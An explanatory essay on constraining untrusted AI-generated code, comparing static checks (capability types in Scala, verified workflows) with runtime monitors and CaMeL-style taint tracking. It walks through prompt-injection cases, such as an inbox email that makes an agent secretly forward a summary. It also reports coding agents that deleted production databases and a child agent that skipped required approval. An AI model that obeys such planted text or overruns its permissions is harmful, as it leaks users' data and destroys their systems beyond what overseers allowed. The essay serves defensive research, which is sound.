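# What checks before execution can guarantee about untrusted AI-generated code, and what must be enforced while it runs

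## Untrusted generated code and the two times it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read files, query a database or send email, together with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Most commonly, the model requests one action at a time. It outputs a structured message with a function's name and arguments, the software runs the function and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Increasingly, the model instead writes a short program that calls the tools, and the software runs it at once, usually with no person reading it. To keep such a program within limits, a mechanism can examine its text before it runs (a static check) or its actions and values while it runs (a runtime check).

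### Programs in place of single calls

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates the difference with a question about which members of a twenty-person team exceeded their travel budget. With single calls, the model requests each person's expenses separately, and more than 2,000 line items enter its context, the text it uses to produce its next output. A program fetches the same records in a loop, adds them up and returns only the names of the two or three people who went over budget. The program also saves time because each separate call requires a full pass through the model.

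Having models write programs instead of single calls does not seem to reduce accuracy, at least with recent models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark, and programs matched or beat single calls for 11 of 14 models. The functions in that test only recorded the calls they received, so it measured whether the calls were correct, not whether they could cause harm.

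With direct calls, the software can check each action with its concrete arguments and refuse it, but it has no information about what the model will request three steps later. A program makes the whole plan available for checking before the first action, including branches that may never run, although its arguments are often expressions whose values do not exist yet. Anthropic noted in November 2025 that generated code also needs resource limits, monitoring and a sandbox (an execution environment that limits which files, system calls and network addresses a program can reach), which add overhead that direct calls avoid. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide for developers, recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval. It also advises checking arguments and permissions on every call, even when the call comes from a program running in OpenAI's isolated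 environment.

### Why the program is untrusted

Code is untrusted when nobody relies on its author to obey the rules. The term doesn't imply suspicion of the user, since an honest request can lead to a harmful action if the model makes a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with the coding agent Claude Code when a small setup error on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live. Instead of removing duplicates, it erased the production system, including a database with years of course data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays a similar account from the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in which a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups. The agent didn't need to write a program to do this, since a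 single call with too much authority was enough.

The other source of trouble is text that the agent reads. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream and does not reliably distinguish them, so an outsider can plant instructions in a document, web page or email. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of her inbox. One message contains instructions to forward the summary to an outside address and not mention it. The agent follows them, and the user sees an ordinary summary.

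The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition where 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with different models and attacks, reports an average success rate of 19.6 per cent of attacked runs when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4 per cent when a heuristic test does. The two sets of figures measure different things, but even the lowest rate is a concern because an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

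Meijer proposes that the agent write its entire program before it reads any data, which solves part of the problem because text that arrives later cannot change the program. He points out that a tool's description may still contain planted instructions, and the model reads that description before it writes anything. An agent that writes a new program after seeing the output of the last one also exposes each new program to whatever that output contained.

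Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, therefore treat the model as possibly collaborating fully with the attacker. This assumption simplifies checking, though it sounds extreme for a commercial model that mostly behaves well. A check based only on what a program can do works the same way whether a bad program came from malice, manipulation or a mistake.

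### The contracts example

The same researchers describe a task that serves well as a test case. An agent must compare confidential contracts held in one directory and write a summary of the changes to one file. The contracts may contain planted instructions. In simplified form, the program it writes might look like this:

```
for old, new in matching_pairs(contracts):
    changes = diff(old, new)
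    notes.add(summarise(changes))
summary_file.write(notes)
```

Here `diff` finds the differences between two texts, and `summarise` sends them to a second language model that has no tools and no memory of earlier requests. The policy, meaning the rule that separates allowed program behaviour from forbidden behaviour, has five clauses:

1. The program reads only the contracts directory.
2. It writes only the summary file.
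3. Contract text, and anything derived from it, reaches nothing else.
4. The program stays within a fixed amount of time and memory.
5. The summary covers the right contracts.

The design by Odersky and colleagues aims to provide the kind of protection described in the first three clauses. They list correctness as a non-goal, and the limit on time and memory is added to their scenario here. The program can't do its job unless `diff` and `summarise` see contract text, so clause 3 must treat them as part of the computation, not as places where the text escapes. This is fair only if the second model retains nothing. Inspecting the four lines above can't confirm that, and Odersky and colleagues make whoever runs the service responsible for ensuring it.

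### From generation to effect

Between the model's output and a changed file lie several stages, and the information available differs at each.

| Stage | What happens | What is available | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model writes the program | The request, tool descriptions and any data already read | The finished text |
| Parsing | A parser turns the text into a structure of calls, loops and branches | Every operation as written | Whether the operations fit together |
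| Static check | A checker accepts or rejects the program | All paths the text allows, declared types, the policy | Future inputs, file contents, the state of the machine |
| Compilation | A compiler translates the program into executable form | The exact instructions that will run | The same inputs and state |
| Execution | The machine carries out one path | Actual values, file names, time and memory used so far | Paths not taken, the rest of this run |
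| Effect | A file changes or a message leaves | What happened | The chance to prevent it |

Programs can fail early because of simple formatting mistakes. In the comparison by Patel and colleagues, the three models that did worse with programs wrote the escape sequence for a line break where an actual line break belonged, and their longer scripts stopped with a syntax error.

The order of compiling and checking varies between systems. Java checks compiled code when it loads a program. In TACIT, a system built by Odersky and colleagues, the agent submits its program as Scala source code, and the compiler checks it during compilation. The check tracks capabilities, which are unforgeable values that a program must hold to use a resource. If the compiler finds an error, nothing runs, and the model can read the error message and try again. Once a TACIT program runs, it can reach files, the network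 and other processes only through one library, which makes further checks. If the program requests a path outside the directory it opened, the library rejects the request when the program makes it.

So even a system built around static checking leaves some checks until the program runs, and the table indicates why. In the contracts program, a checker can determine from the text that only `summary_file` is written, but not how many contracts the directory will hold at run time or how long they will be. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) formally models this gap by giving each program an input tape whose contents are not available to the enforcement mechanism in advance. The tape holds user input and the outcome of every choice that the program text does not determine.

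A check before execution can also catch what a runtime monitor can miss. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper observe in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that program text compactly represents everything the program could do, so it holds information about alternatives and the future that no single run reveals. If the contracts program had a branch that emailed a contract to an outsider on the last day of the month, a checker could find the branch on any day, but a monitor that saw only the program's actions would detect nothing wrong until that day.

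### What a checker's approval means

A checker can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by rejecting a program that would have obeyed the policy, or miss a violation by accepting a program that can break it. Under stated assumptions, a sound checker misses no violations: every behaviour of every program it accepts complies with the policy. Soundness does not limit false alarms, and a checker that rejects every program is sound but useless. How much legitimate work a checker lets through therefore matters as much as the proof that it is sound.

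A code scanner can establish less. It searches a program for known bad patterns. A match may be good reason to reject the program, but a program with no matches may still do harm in a way the patterns don't cover. Both tools work before execution, so Hamlen and colleagues class ordinary virus scanners as static analyses alongside type checkers. The phrase "passed a static check" therefore means little unless one knows which kind of tool was used.

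Soundness also guarantees only that an accepted program meets the policy as written, which may leave out something the user took for granted. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a program that deletes every text file because that program is shorter. If the written requirement is only that the two files be gone afterwards, a sound checker will accept the program. To rule it out, the requirement also needs to include the condition that all other files stay as they were.

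The stated assumptions concern the trusted computing base, which is every component that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. TACIT's trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the library, the runtime that executes the program and, if the task needs one, the local language model that handles confidential text. The reusable part of the harness is about 1,000 lines of code, not counting the compiler and the runtime.

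People can examine a small mechanism more thoroughly than a large one. Schneider and colleagues contrast Windows 2000, which has millions of lines of source code, with a proof checker of about six pages. They also describe a way to remove the compiler from the trusted base. The compiler attaches machine-checkable evidence to its output, and a much smaller program verifies that evidence before the code runs. A compiler bug may then produce code that fails verification, but it cannot make bad code pass.

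### Three kinds of policy

Formally, a policy is a condition on the set of all executions a program could produce. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish three familiar kinds by how much of that set one must examine.

An access-control policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up at some finite point of a single execution. For example, if a policy forbids any write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts, one such write violates the policy, whatever the program does next. Clauses 1 and 2 of the contracts policy are also safety properties.

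Availability policies apply to a single execution and set no time limit. For example, a policy might say that no user may be locked out of a resource forever. We can't establish at any point during the run that a program has broken this rule, because it might release the resource one step later. Clause 4 also addresses availability but sets fixed limits, so a program breaks it at a definite moment, when it uses one second or one megabyte too many.

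Information-flow policies specify where data, and anything derived from it, may go. Checking whether a program obeys one requires comparing executions. Suppose the contracts program contacted a harmless public website whenever a contract contained a penalty clause, and otherwise did nothing. A run without the contact contains no suspicious action, yet anyone watching the website's traffic can infer that the penalty clause is absent. The program leaks information because it would have behaved differently with other contracts. Clause 3 is an information-flow policy, and the first two clauses cannot replace it, because a program can have permission to read a file and to use a network service without having permission to send the file's contents to that service.

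Clause 5 fits none of the three. Someone could turn it into a formal policy by listing the right contracts in advance, but a request to "compare the contracts" doesn't include that list, and perhaps only the user knows which contracts they meant.

Designers of these systems disagree about whether to rely mainly on checks before execution or on enforcement during it. Meijer and Odersky and colleagues argue that a sound checker should establish compliance before the program starts, so that a forbidden action never begins. Others would rely on the execution environment, where monitors and sandboxes work with real values and do not have to predict what the program will do. Schneider and colleagues favour assigning each clause of the policy to the stage where it can be decided, with a runtime check wherever a proof in advance is impossible or takes more effort than it saves.

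## The case for proving safety before the program runs

Meijer's main argument for checking programs beforehand is that detection comes too late. An agent can send an email or delete a database in a single step, and often nobody can undo it. A security team that reviews an agent's logs finds a leak only after it has happened. Asking the user to approve every action doesn't work for long either, because people tire of the warnings and click "Allow". Even if a monitor stops the agent partway, some damage can already be done. In Meijer's inbox example, the agent has already fetched and processed private emails by the time the monitor detects the forbidden message. This last point is weaker than the others, because the user asked the agent to fetch those emails, and a monitor that blocks the outgoing message in time prevents the leak.

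A proof from a sound check also covers every input the program could receive, including a contract that an attacker has yet to write. By contrast, developers evaluate models by running them on test tasks. Meijer compares this to software testing, which can show that a program has bugs but not that it has none. Model output also varies from run to run, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

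The guarantee doesn't depend on the model either. When Odersky and colleagues switched off the type protection in their tests, the number of leaked secrets varied by model. With the protection on, neither of the two models they tested leaked any. The check also adds no runtime monitoring overhead, and a rejected program never runs, so it leaves no changes to undo. That last benefit applies only to violations the checker catches. An accepted program can still stop halfway because a disk is full or a server doesn't respond.

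Finally, limits on individual resources can't enforce an information-flow policy such as clause 3 of the contracts policy, because each step of a leak may be permitted on its own. A checker has to track data inside the program, which Odersky and colleagues do with types.

### Permissions recorded in types

In most languages, a type tells the compiler what shape a value has, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that adds a list of the capabilities a value can use. This list is its capture set. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. A function that takes some text and writes it to that file has this type:

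```
(s: String) => f.write(s)     has type     String ->{f} Unit
```

`String` is the type of the input, `Unit` means the function returns nothing useful, and `{f}` is the capture set. A function with an empty capture set, such as one of type `String -> String`, is called pure. It can calculate, but it can't write a file, contact a server or print. The arrow `=>` marks a function that may use any capability.

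The compiler infers these sets and errs on the side of including too much. For example, `f` appears in the set even if the write to `f` is in a branch that never runs. The compiler accepts a function where the surrounding code expects capture set B only if the function's own set is contained in B, so a function may have less authority than expected but not more.

TACIT uses this rule to protect confidential data. When a program reads a file that the user has marked as confidential, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which in simplified form looks like this:

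```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here `T` is the type of the hidden content and `U` is the type of the result computed from it. The program can't take the content out. It can only pass a function to `map`, which runs it on the content and returns the result in a new wrapper. The arrow in `op: T -> U` protects the content by requiring the function to be pure. Another method reveals the content, but calling it requires a separate capability that the agent doesn't have.

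In the contracts example, each contract arrives as a `Classified[String]`. The calls to `diff` and `summarise` happen inside the wrapper, so the summary is still wrapped when the program writes it. The library allows wrapped text to be written only to files in protected locations, so whoever sets up the task has to put the summary file in one. If the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent receives a row of asterisks.

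The type system treats `summarise` as pure even though it calls a second language model. The types prevent the agent's program from passing that model any capabilities.

### Type-checking two functions

Odersky and colleagues give an example of permitted code in which a program tidies up a confidential piece of text called `secret`:

```
secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)
```

The compiler checks it as follows:

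1. `secret` has type `Classified[String]`, so `map` expects a function of type `String -> U`, for some `U` that the compiler has yet to determine.
2. The underscore stands for the function's input, which must be a `String`.
3. `trim` removes spaces at the ends and `toUpperCase` changes the letters to capitals. Both return a `String` and neither needs a capability.
4. The function uses nothing else from the surrounding program, so its capture set is empty and its type is `String -> String`.
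5. This matches what `map` expects, with `U` equal to `String`. The compiler accepts the program, and the result has type `Classified[String]`.

In one of their test runs, an agent tried something else. It had opened a file as `outFile` and wrote to it from inside `map`:

```
classifiedRecs.map { content => outFile.write(content) }
```

1. `classifiedRecs` is also a `Classified[String]`, so `map` again expects a function of type `String -> U`.
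2. `content` is a `String`, and `write` returns `Unit`.
3. The function refers to `outFile`, which the program defined outside it and which is a capability for a file. The compiler adds `outFile` to the capture set, and the function's type becomes `String ->{outFile} Unit`.
4. `map` allows only the empty set, and `{outFile}` isn't contained in it. The compiler reports that `outFile` can't flow into the empty capture set, and nothing runs.

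The compiler didn't consider what the text contained or where the file was. In this run, `outFile` was inside a directory named `secrets`, so the write may well have been harmless. Deciding by capability alone means rejecting some harmless programs, although here the agent could easily have rewritten the program to use the library's method for writing wrapped text.

### Capabilities that expire

A capability is most dangerous when a program keeps it after finishing the task that required it. In TACIT, a program gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a directory and a block of code. The library creates a file-system capability, passes it to the block, and withdraws it when the block ends.

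Returning a function that reads a file later would let a program keep the access after the block ends. But the function's type would include the file-system capability in its capture set. That capability exists only inside the block, and the type of the block's result must be valid outside it, so the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects programs that store the capability in a list or an outside variable. In one recorded run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block. Each handle carried the capability of the file system it came from, so the compiler rejected the list.

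This also stops a program from requesting new access while it handles a secret. Calling `requestFileSystem` requires an input/output capability, which a pure function doesn't have, so the function inside `map` can't open a directory and write the secret there. The library grants network and command access the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands in place of the directory.

### What safe mode forbids

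These guarantees would fail if the agent's program could remove a capability from a type. Ordinary Scala has features that do this. A cast, for example, instructs the compiler to treat a value as if it had a different type. With an unchecked cast, an agent could relabel the function that writes to `outFile` as pure and pass it to `map`. TACIT therefore compiles all agent code in safe mode, a restricted version of Scala with six rules:

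- The program may not use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
- It may not use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around capture checking.
- It may not use the `@unchecked` annotation, which turns off some compiler checks.
- It may not use reflection, which looks up classes and methods by name during the run, where the compiler can't see them.
- The compiler must track capabilities, missing values and every change to a variable.
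- The program may use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.

Tracking changes to variables matters because a program can leak a secret without using a file. If a function passed to `map` could copy a secret into a variable outside it, the program could print that variable on the next line.

Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because events such as division by zero or running out of memory can cause one anywhere. An exception's message could contain a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions during the run and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap.

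### What the guarantee rests on

Odersky and colleagues list three properties that a language needs for this approach. These properties aren't specific to Scala, although the researchers consider it the only production-ready language that currently tracks capabilities in types.

**Capability safety** means that a program cannot forge a capability or drop the record that an operation needs one. **Capability completeness** means that every safety-relevant effect requires a capability, except effects the runtime can contain, such as exceptions. **Local purity** means that the type system can express that one part of a program uses only certain capabilities, or none, without restricting the rest.

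The argument for secrecy depends on all three properties. Local purity means that the function inside `map` holds no capabilities, capability safety means that it can't make one, and capability completeness means that it can't affect the outside world without one. So whatever the function computes from the secret can leave only through its result, which `map` wraps.

The argument is only as reliable as the components that provide these properties. Besides TACIT's trusted computing base, the design relies on some standard library code, the people who set up the agent's environment, and any outside commands they permit.

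| Trusted component | What it must get right |
|---|---|
| Scala compiler, with capture checking and safe mode | Finds every capability a function can use and enforces the six rules |
| TACIT's capability library | Grants only the access its types describe |
| Runtime | Executes the compiled program correctly |
| Local language model, if the task needs one | Keeps confidential text to itself |
| Standard library code that the compiler assumes is safe, and modules marked `@assumeSafe` | Have no hidden effects that other code could notice |
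| Environment definition | Marks all confidential data and grants only what the task needs |
| Permitted outside commands | Do no harm, since the type system doesn't control separate processes |

The `@assumeSafe` mark exists because useful library code sometimes breaks the rules harmlessly. A cache, for example, stores earlier results in a variable that the compiler doesn't track. A programmer has to verify, by hand or with a formal proof, that the variable holds nothing else, and a mistake would undermine the guarantee for every program that uses the module.

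The existing proofs cover the core of the type system, but not the complete tool that an agent would use. Researchers have proved that the base type system of capture checking is sound, with a computer verifying every step. Safe mode builds on that system and adds its own rules. Odersky and colleagues say that a further argument would establish that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity, but their paper does not give that argument.

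### Verifying a plan as data

A type such as `String -> String` limits what a function can affect, but it doesn't specify what the program should achieve. The plans that Meijer verifies can include more detailed rules. The model writes each plan as a JSON workflow, in which every step names a tool, its arguments, a label for the result and the next step. For a request to summarise the inbox, one step fetches the emails, another summarises them, and a third returns the summary. The software can translate the plan into a plain-language explanation for the user, run it, or pass it to a verifier.

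Suppose the description of the mail-fetching tool contains a planted instruction to send every summary to an outside address, and the model adds a step to the workflow that does so. To catch this, Meijer writes a rule that forbids the fetching tool's result (the source) from reaching the body of an outgoing email (the sink) when the recipient is outside the company. The verifier traces the fetched emails into the summary, and the summary into the body of an email to an outside recipient, so the workflow never starts. Meijer suggests using existing code-analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep for this search.

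The email rule covers only the tool it was written for. A workflow that posted the summary to a public web page would pass unless somebody had written another rule for that tool. TACIT avoids this problem because a pure function has no access to any outlet, including ones that nobody thought to list. But the email rule lets a summary go to colleagues, while TACIT would need a library function built for that purpose.

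For requirements about results, Meijer uses preconditions and postconditions, which state what must be true before and after a step. A theorem prover such as Z3, or a language with a built-in verifier such as Dafny, can then check whether the steps together achieve what the user asked for.

Let F be the set of files before the program runs and F′ the set afterwards. The incomplete requirement, that foo.txt and bar.txt be gone, is:

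```
foo.txt ∉ F′   and   bar.txt ∉ F′
```

The tool `delete_file` takes a pattern, and its postcondition is that no file matching the pattern is in F′. Both names match `*.txt`, so the verifier accepts the model's plan to delete every text file.

Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what an action leaves unchanged. The term comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Meijer extends the tool's postcondition to require that any file not matching the pattern exists afterwards if and only if it existed before. He concludes that the `*.txt` plan now fails.

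It takes one more step than that. The `*.txt` call still removes both files, so it still meets the workflow's requirement as written. The workflow needs a frame condition of its own:

```
for every file x other than foo.txt and bar.txt:   x ∈ F′ exactly if x ∈ F
```

Suppose notes.txt existed at the start. It matches `*.txt`, so it isn't in F′. This violates the new condition, so the verifier rejects the plan. The tool's frame condition is needed so that the verifier can accept the right plan, which calls `delete_file` once for each file. The verifier must show that notes.txt survives both calls, and it can't do so if the tool's contract doesn't rule out other deletions.

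Even the corrected requirement covers only whether files exist. If the agent also had a tool for editing files, a plan that emptied notes.txt would satisfy it. Writing a complete specification is hard for people, and a model's attempt may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was syntactically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its test used planning problems rather than security policies, so current error rates for policies may be quite different.

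Odersky and colleagues prefer types partly for this reason. They accept that types express less than full specifications but argue that precise specifications are often unavailable. In their design, people review a short list of tools and permissions before the agent starts, and the compiler checks every program against that list.

### The older idea of proof-carrying code

Checking a program can be much easier than writing one that passes. Meijer compares this to the check digit on a credit card and the security features of a banknote.

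In 1997, George Necula introduced a very general form of the idea, called proof-carrying code. The consumer, meaning whoever will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The producer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the consumer runs a small checker that verifies the proof against the program. The consumer therefore doesn't have to trust the producer. If somebody alters the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof is still valid, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy.

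A language model suits the role of producer because it can make many attempts and nobody has to trust any of them. Meijer says his proposal requires the agent to produce proofs, but in his examples the model writes only the workflow, and the verifier has to find the proof or the violation. In TACIT, the model's program may include some type annotations, and the compiler infers the rest. This makes the model's job easier but requires trusting the whole Scala compiler, whereas Necula's consumer needs to trust only a proof checker and the policy.

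### Code written in the middle of a run

In TACIT, a program arrives from outside as a complete snippet. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same type checks to a program that requests more code from a model while it is running. The programmer writes a call such as `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")`, which marks a gap in the program and specifies the type of value that belongs there. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it at that point, with the same variables and tools in scope, and sends any errors back to the model for another try.

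The scope then serves as the agent's set of permissions. A snippet can use a file or network connection only if the surrounding code holds a capability for it. The programmer can grant read access in one phase of a task and withhold network access in the next. As in TACIT, blocking reflection and outside processes requires safe mode, which Zhao and colleagues recommend.

The compiler accepts or rejects each snippet as a whole. In one example, a model writes two lines. The first subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, and the second returns text where the program expects a number. Python would run the subtraction before the mistake surfaced, but LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100.

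This protection applies to each snippet, not the whole task. An accepted snippet can contain further `agent` calls, and the model writes the code for these only when execution reaches them. If the model can't produce acceptable code for an inner call, the outer snippet has already done part of its work, and the type check doesn't undo that work.

The approach completes fewer tasks than ordinary tool calls, at least for now. LACUNA solved 76.0 per cent of 392 customer-service tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the same model solved 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 percentage points. They expect better prompts or fine-tuning to improve the results.

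### Rules about order

Some policies concern the order of actions, such as requiring a person to approve a change before the agent makes it. Such rules are easily lost when one agent delegates to another. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about the agent Goose, in which a parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but a child agent started in automatic mode and ran a sensitive tool without asking for approval.

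ETAS is a programming language in which the type of an agent or function includes the operations it may request. The compiler keeps one record of the operations that can reach the outside world and another that summarises every request in order, including those that another part of the program intercepts. In a dry run, for example, the program intercepts a request to change a file and does nothing. Many type systems of this kind would drop that request from the function's type because it never reaches the outside world. ETAS keeps it in the summary, so the compiler can still report that an agent meant only to read may try to write.

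A rule can then restrict the permitted sequences. Let E be the set of all operations, G the approval requests and W the writes. An asterisk means any number of operations from a set, including none. The rule that approval comes before writing allows sequences of these two forms:

```
(E without W)*                      no write ever happens
(E without W)*  then  G  then  E*   no write until an approval request, then anything
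```

If the compiler can show that every path through the program has one of these forms, the rule needs no further enforcement. Where it can't, it leaves a residual check, a runtime check kept because the compiler couldn't complete the proof in advance. Here the residual check is a small monitor that reads the requests in order and blocks the first one that would break the rule.

Under the formula, one approval request is enough for any number of later writes, including writes the person never saw. The rule also requires the program only to request approval, not to receive it. In Tan and colleagues' example, an ordinary `if` statement tests whether the person agreed, and the system that carries out the write is responsible for checking consent again. They prove that their rules hold for a simplified core of the language. The proof does not rule out bugs in the compiler that people would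 use, which is a separate program written in Rust.

### Can anyone verify a plan that doesn't exist yet?

Dantas and colleagues raise an objection that would rule out this approach for most agents. Many agents don't begin with a fixed plan, but look at a file or a web page, decide what to do next, and write more code. The static methods covered in the researchers' survey can't verify such agents in advance because they need a finite workflow that is complete before the agent starts. The researchers therefore call static verification before execution "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and recommend runtime monitoring.

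The objection is correct about verification before deployment, when the agent's snippets don't exist yet. But once the model has written a snippet, the compiler can check it before any of it runs, as happens in both TACIT and LACUNA. This fits the survey's definition of verification before execution, which requires a complete plan before the system acts on it. The 38 studies it reviews include neither system, which may explain why the survey treats the limits of fixed workflows as limits of static checking in general.

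The snippet can also contain loops and recursion, because a capture set describes what a function can use however often the program calls it. Odersky and colleagues point out that tracing precisely which functions a program can call through its variables takes exponential time in the worst case. Capture sets avoid this by letting the compiler check each function from its own text and the types of what it uses.

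In TACIT, if each snippet keeps confidential data safe, the whole session does too. Suppose an agent summarises a confidential contract in one snippet, and the user then asks how long the summary is. The wrapped summary is still available, although the file access from the first snippet has expired. The agent writes a second snippet that computes the length inside `map`. The user sees the number, but the agent sees only asterisks. The wrapper carries the restriction from one snippet to the next, so the compiler doesn't need to know in advance what later snippets will contain.

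Other rules are harder to check one snippet at a time. If the policy allows ten emails per session, eleven snippets that each send one email can all pass a check that looks only at the current snippet. The types show that each snippet can send email, but not how many emails earlier snippets sent. A checker could apply the limit before each snippet runs if it received the current count, but another component would have to keep that count during execution.

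## The case for enforcing rules while the program runs

A counter outside the agent's programs can easily enforce a limit of ten emails per session. Every request to send an email goes through the counter, which blocks any after the tenth. This works whether the requests come from one program or eleven, even if nobody could have predicted their number from the program text.

A runtime check only has to examine the value a program actually produces, while a static checker has to consider every value it might produce. Suppose a program finds a colleague's address in an email and sends him a reminder. The program text shows that the address comes from an email, but not what the address is. When the program tries to send the reminder, the address is known, and the enforcement software can look it up in the user's contacts.

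A runtime check also doesn't reject a program for something it never does. Capture checking may reject a program because of a write in a branch that never runs, but a monitor would allow the program to run.

The most practical argument for enforcing rules while the program runs is that some code can't realistically be checked beforehand. Coding agents run compilers, test suites and shell scripts that other people wrote, some of which exist only as compiled binaries, and nobody is going to add type annotations to all of them. TACIT's types don't control outside commands either, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. An operating system can restrict a program written in any language, because every program needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection.

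The main drawback is that a runtime check can refuse an action only when the program attempts it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses a security alert and then isolates the affected computer, an action that requires approval. If the plan contains no approval step, a runtime check blocks the isolation only after the agent has made the model and tool calls for the analysis. Those calls are wasted, but the delay does no harm provided the earlier actions were harmless.

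### A monitor with two states

A reference monitor intercepts every security-relevant action and allows or blocks it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes how to drive one with a security automaton, a simple machine that remembers what it needs to know about earlier actions. His example stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Meijer's inbox example needs a similar rule, "no external email after reading the inbox", which takes two states:

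```
     start
       |
       v
  +----------+     read the inbox     +----------+
  | NOT READ | ---------------------> |   READ   |
  +----------+                        +----------+
  stays here for any                  stays here for any
  other action                        action except an
                                      external email
```

The automaton's transition function, δ, gives the set of states that can follow each combination of state and action:

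```
δ(NOT READ, read the inbox)  = {READ}
δ(NOT READ, anything else)   = {NOT READ}
δ(READ, external email)      = {}
δ(READ, anything else)       = {READ}
```

An empty set means that the action violates the policy. If an agent's program follows the planted instruction in Meijer's example, the monitor works as follows:

1. The program starts, and the automaton is in state NOT READ. At this point, the program could still send an external email.
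2. The program asks to fetch the inbox. The monitor allows this and changes the state to READ.
3. The program summarises the messages, and the state stays the same.
4. The program tries to email the summary to an outside address. The set of next states is empty, so the monitor stops the program before the message leaves.

The monitor checks what kind of action the program requests and, for emails, whether the recipient is external, but it doesn't examine the text. Once the program has read the inbox, the monitor therefore blocks all external email, including a message telling a client that the user is running late. This rule is stricter than "no inbox content may leave" because a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and a rule about content is an information-flow policy, which is not a safety property.

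Monitors are easy to combine. Several running side by side enforce all their rules, so the ten-email counter could run next to the inbox monitor without changes to either.

Schneider describes several places to put a monitor. File operations already pass through the operating system, so a check there adds little overhead. A virtual machine, such as Java's, can check each method call. A tool can also edit the program before it runs and insert a check before every relevant instruction. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes for Intel's x86 machine code and for the Java virtual machine, so this method works on compiled programs too.

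Each arrangement works only if the program cannot change the monitor's state, the monitor can stop the program, and every relevant action reaches the monitor. The last condition is hard to meet because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. If it can post to a web page or start a separate mail program, the policy's author must count those actions as external emails too. Meijer's source-and-sink rule has the same weakness.

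When a program is about to break the rule, Schneider's monitor terminates it. A monitor could instead block the action, report that it did so, and let the program try something else. This seems more useful for an agent, since the model can write another program or explain the problem to the user. Neither response can make the agent finish its task. In Schneider's example, an automaton prevents a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but the seller can still stop and deliver nothing.

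### CaMeL and labelled values

The software needs a record of where text came from to block inbox content while letting the message to the client through. Taint tracking provides that record by labelling values by origin and copying the labels to whatever the program computes from them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this in an interpreter for a restricted version of Python.

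CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads emails or documents. Another model, the reader, processes them but has no tools. An instruction planted in an email or document can mislead the reader, but it never reaches the planner.

Separating the models isn't enough by itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in his design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The model that reads the notes has to extract the address, so an attacker who can edit them can make it return a different one. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

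CaMeL's labels address this problem. The following program is a simplified version of an example that Willison gives:

```
email = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request, before any tool runs.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and attaches labels to `email` that record where it came from and who may read it.
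3. The reader extracts an address. The interpreter stores it in `address` and gives it the labels of `email`, from which it derives. The planner sees neither value.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy function, which allows or denies the call.
5. The policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the email goes out. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

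According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the resulting protection prevents untrusted data from adding a new step to the plan, but the data can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes.

The labels can also enforce clause 3 of the contracts policy. If only the user may read the contracts, `changes` and `notes` inherit that restriction. A policy function can let the program write the notes to a file that only the user can open and block the program from sending them anywhere else.

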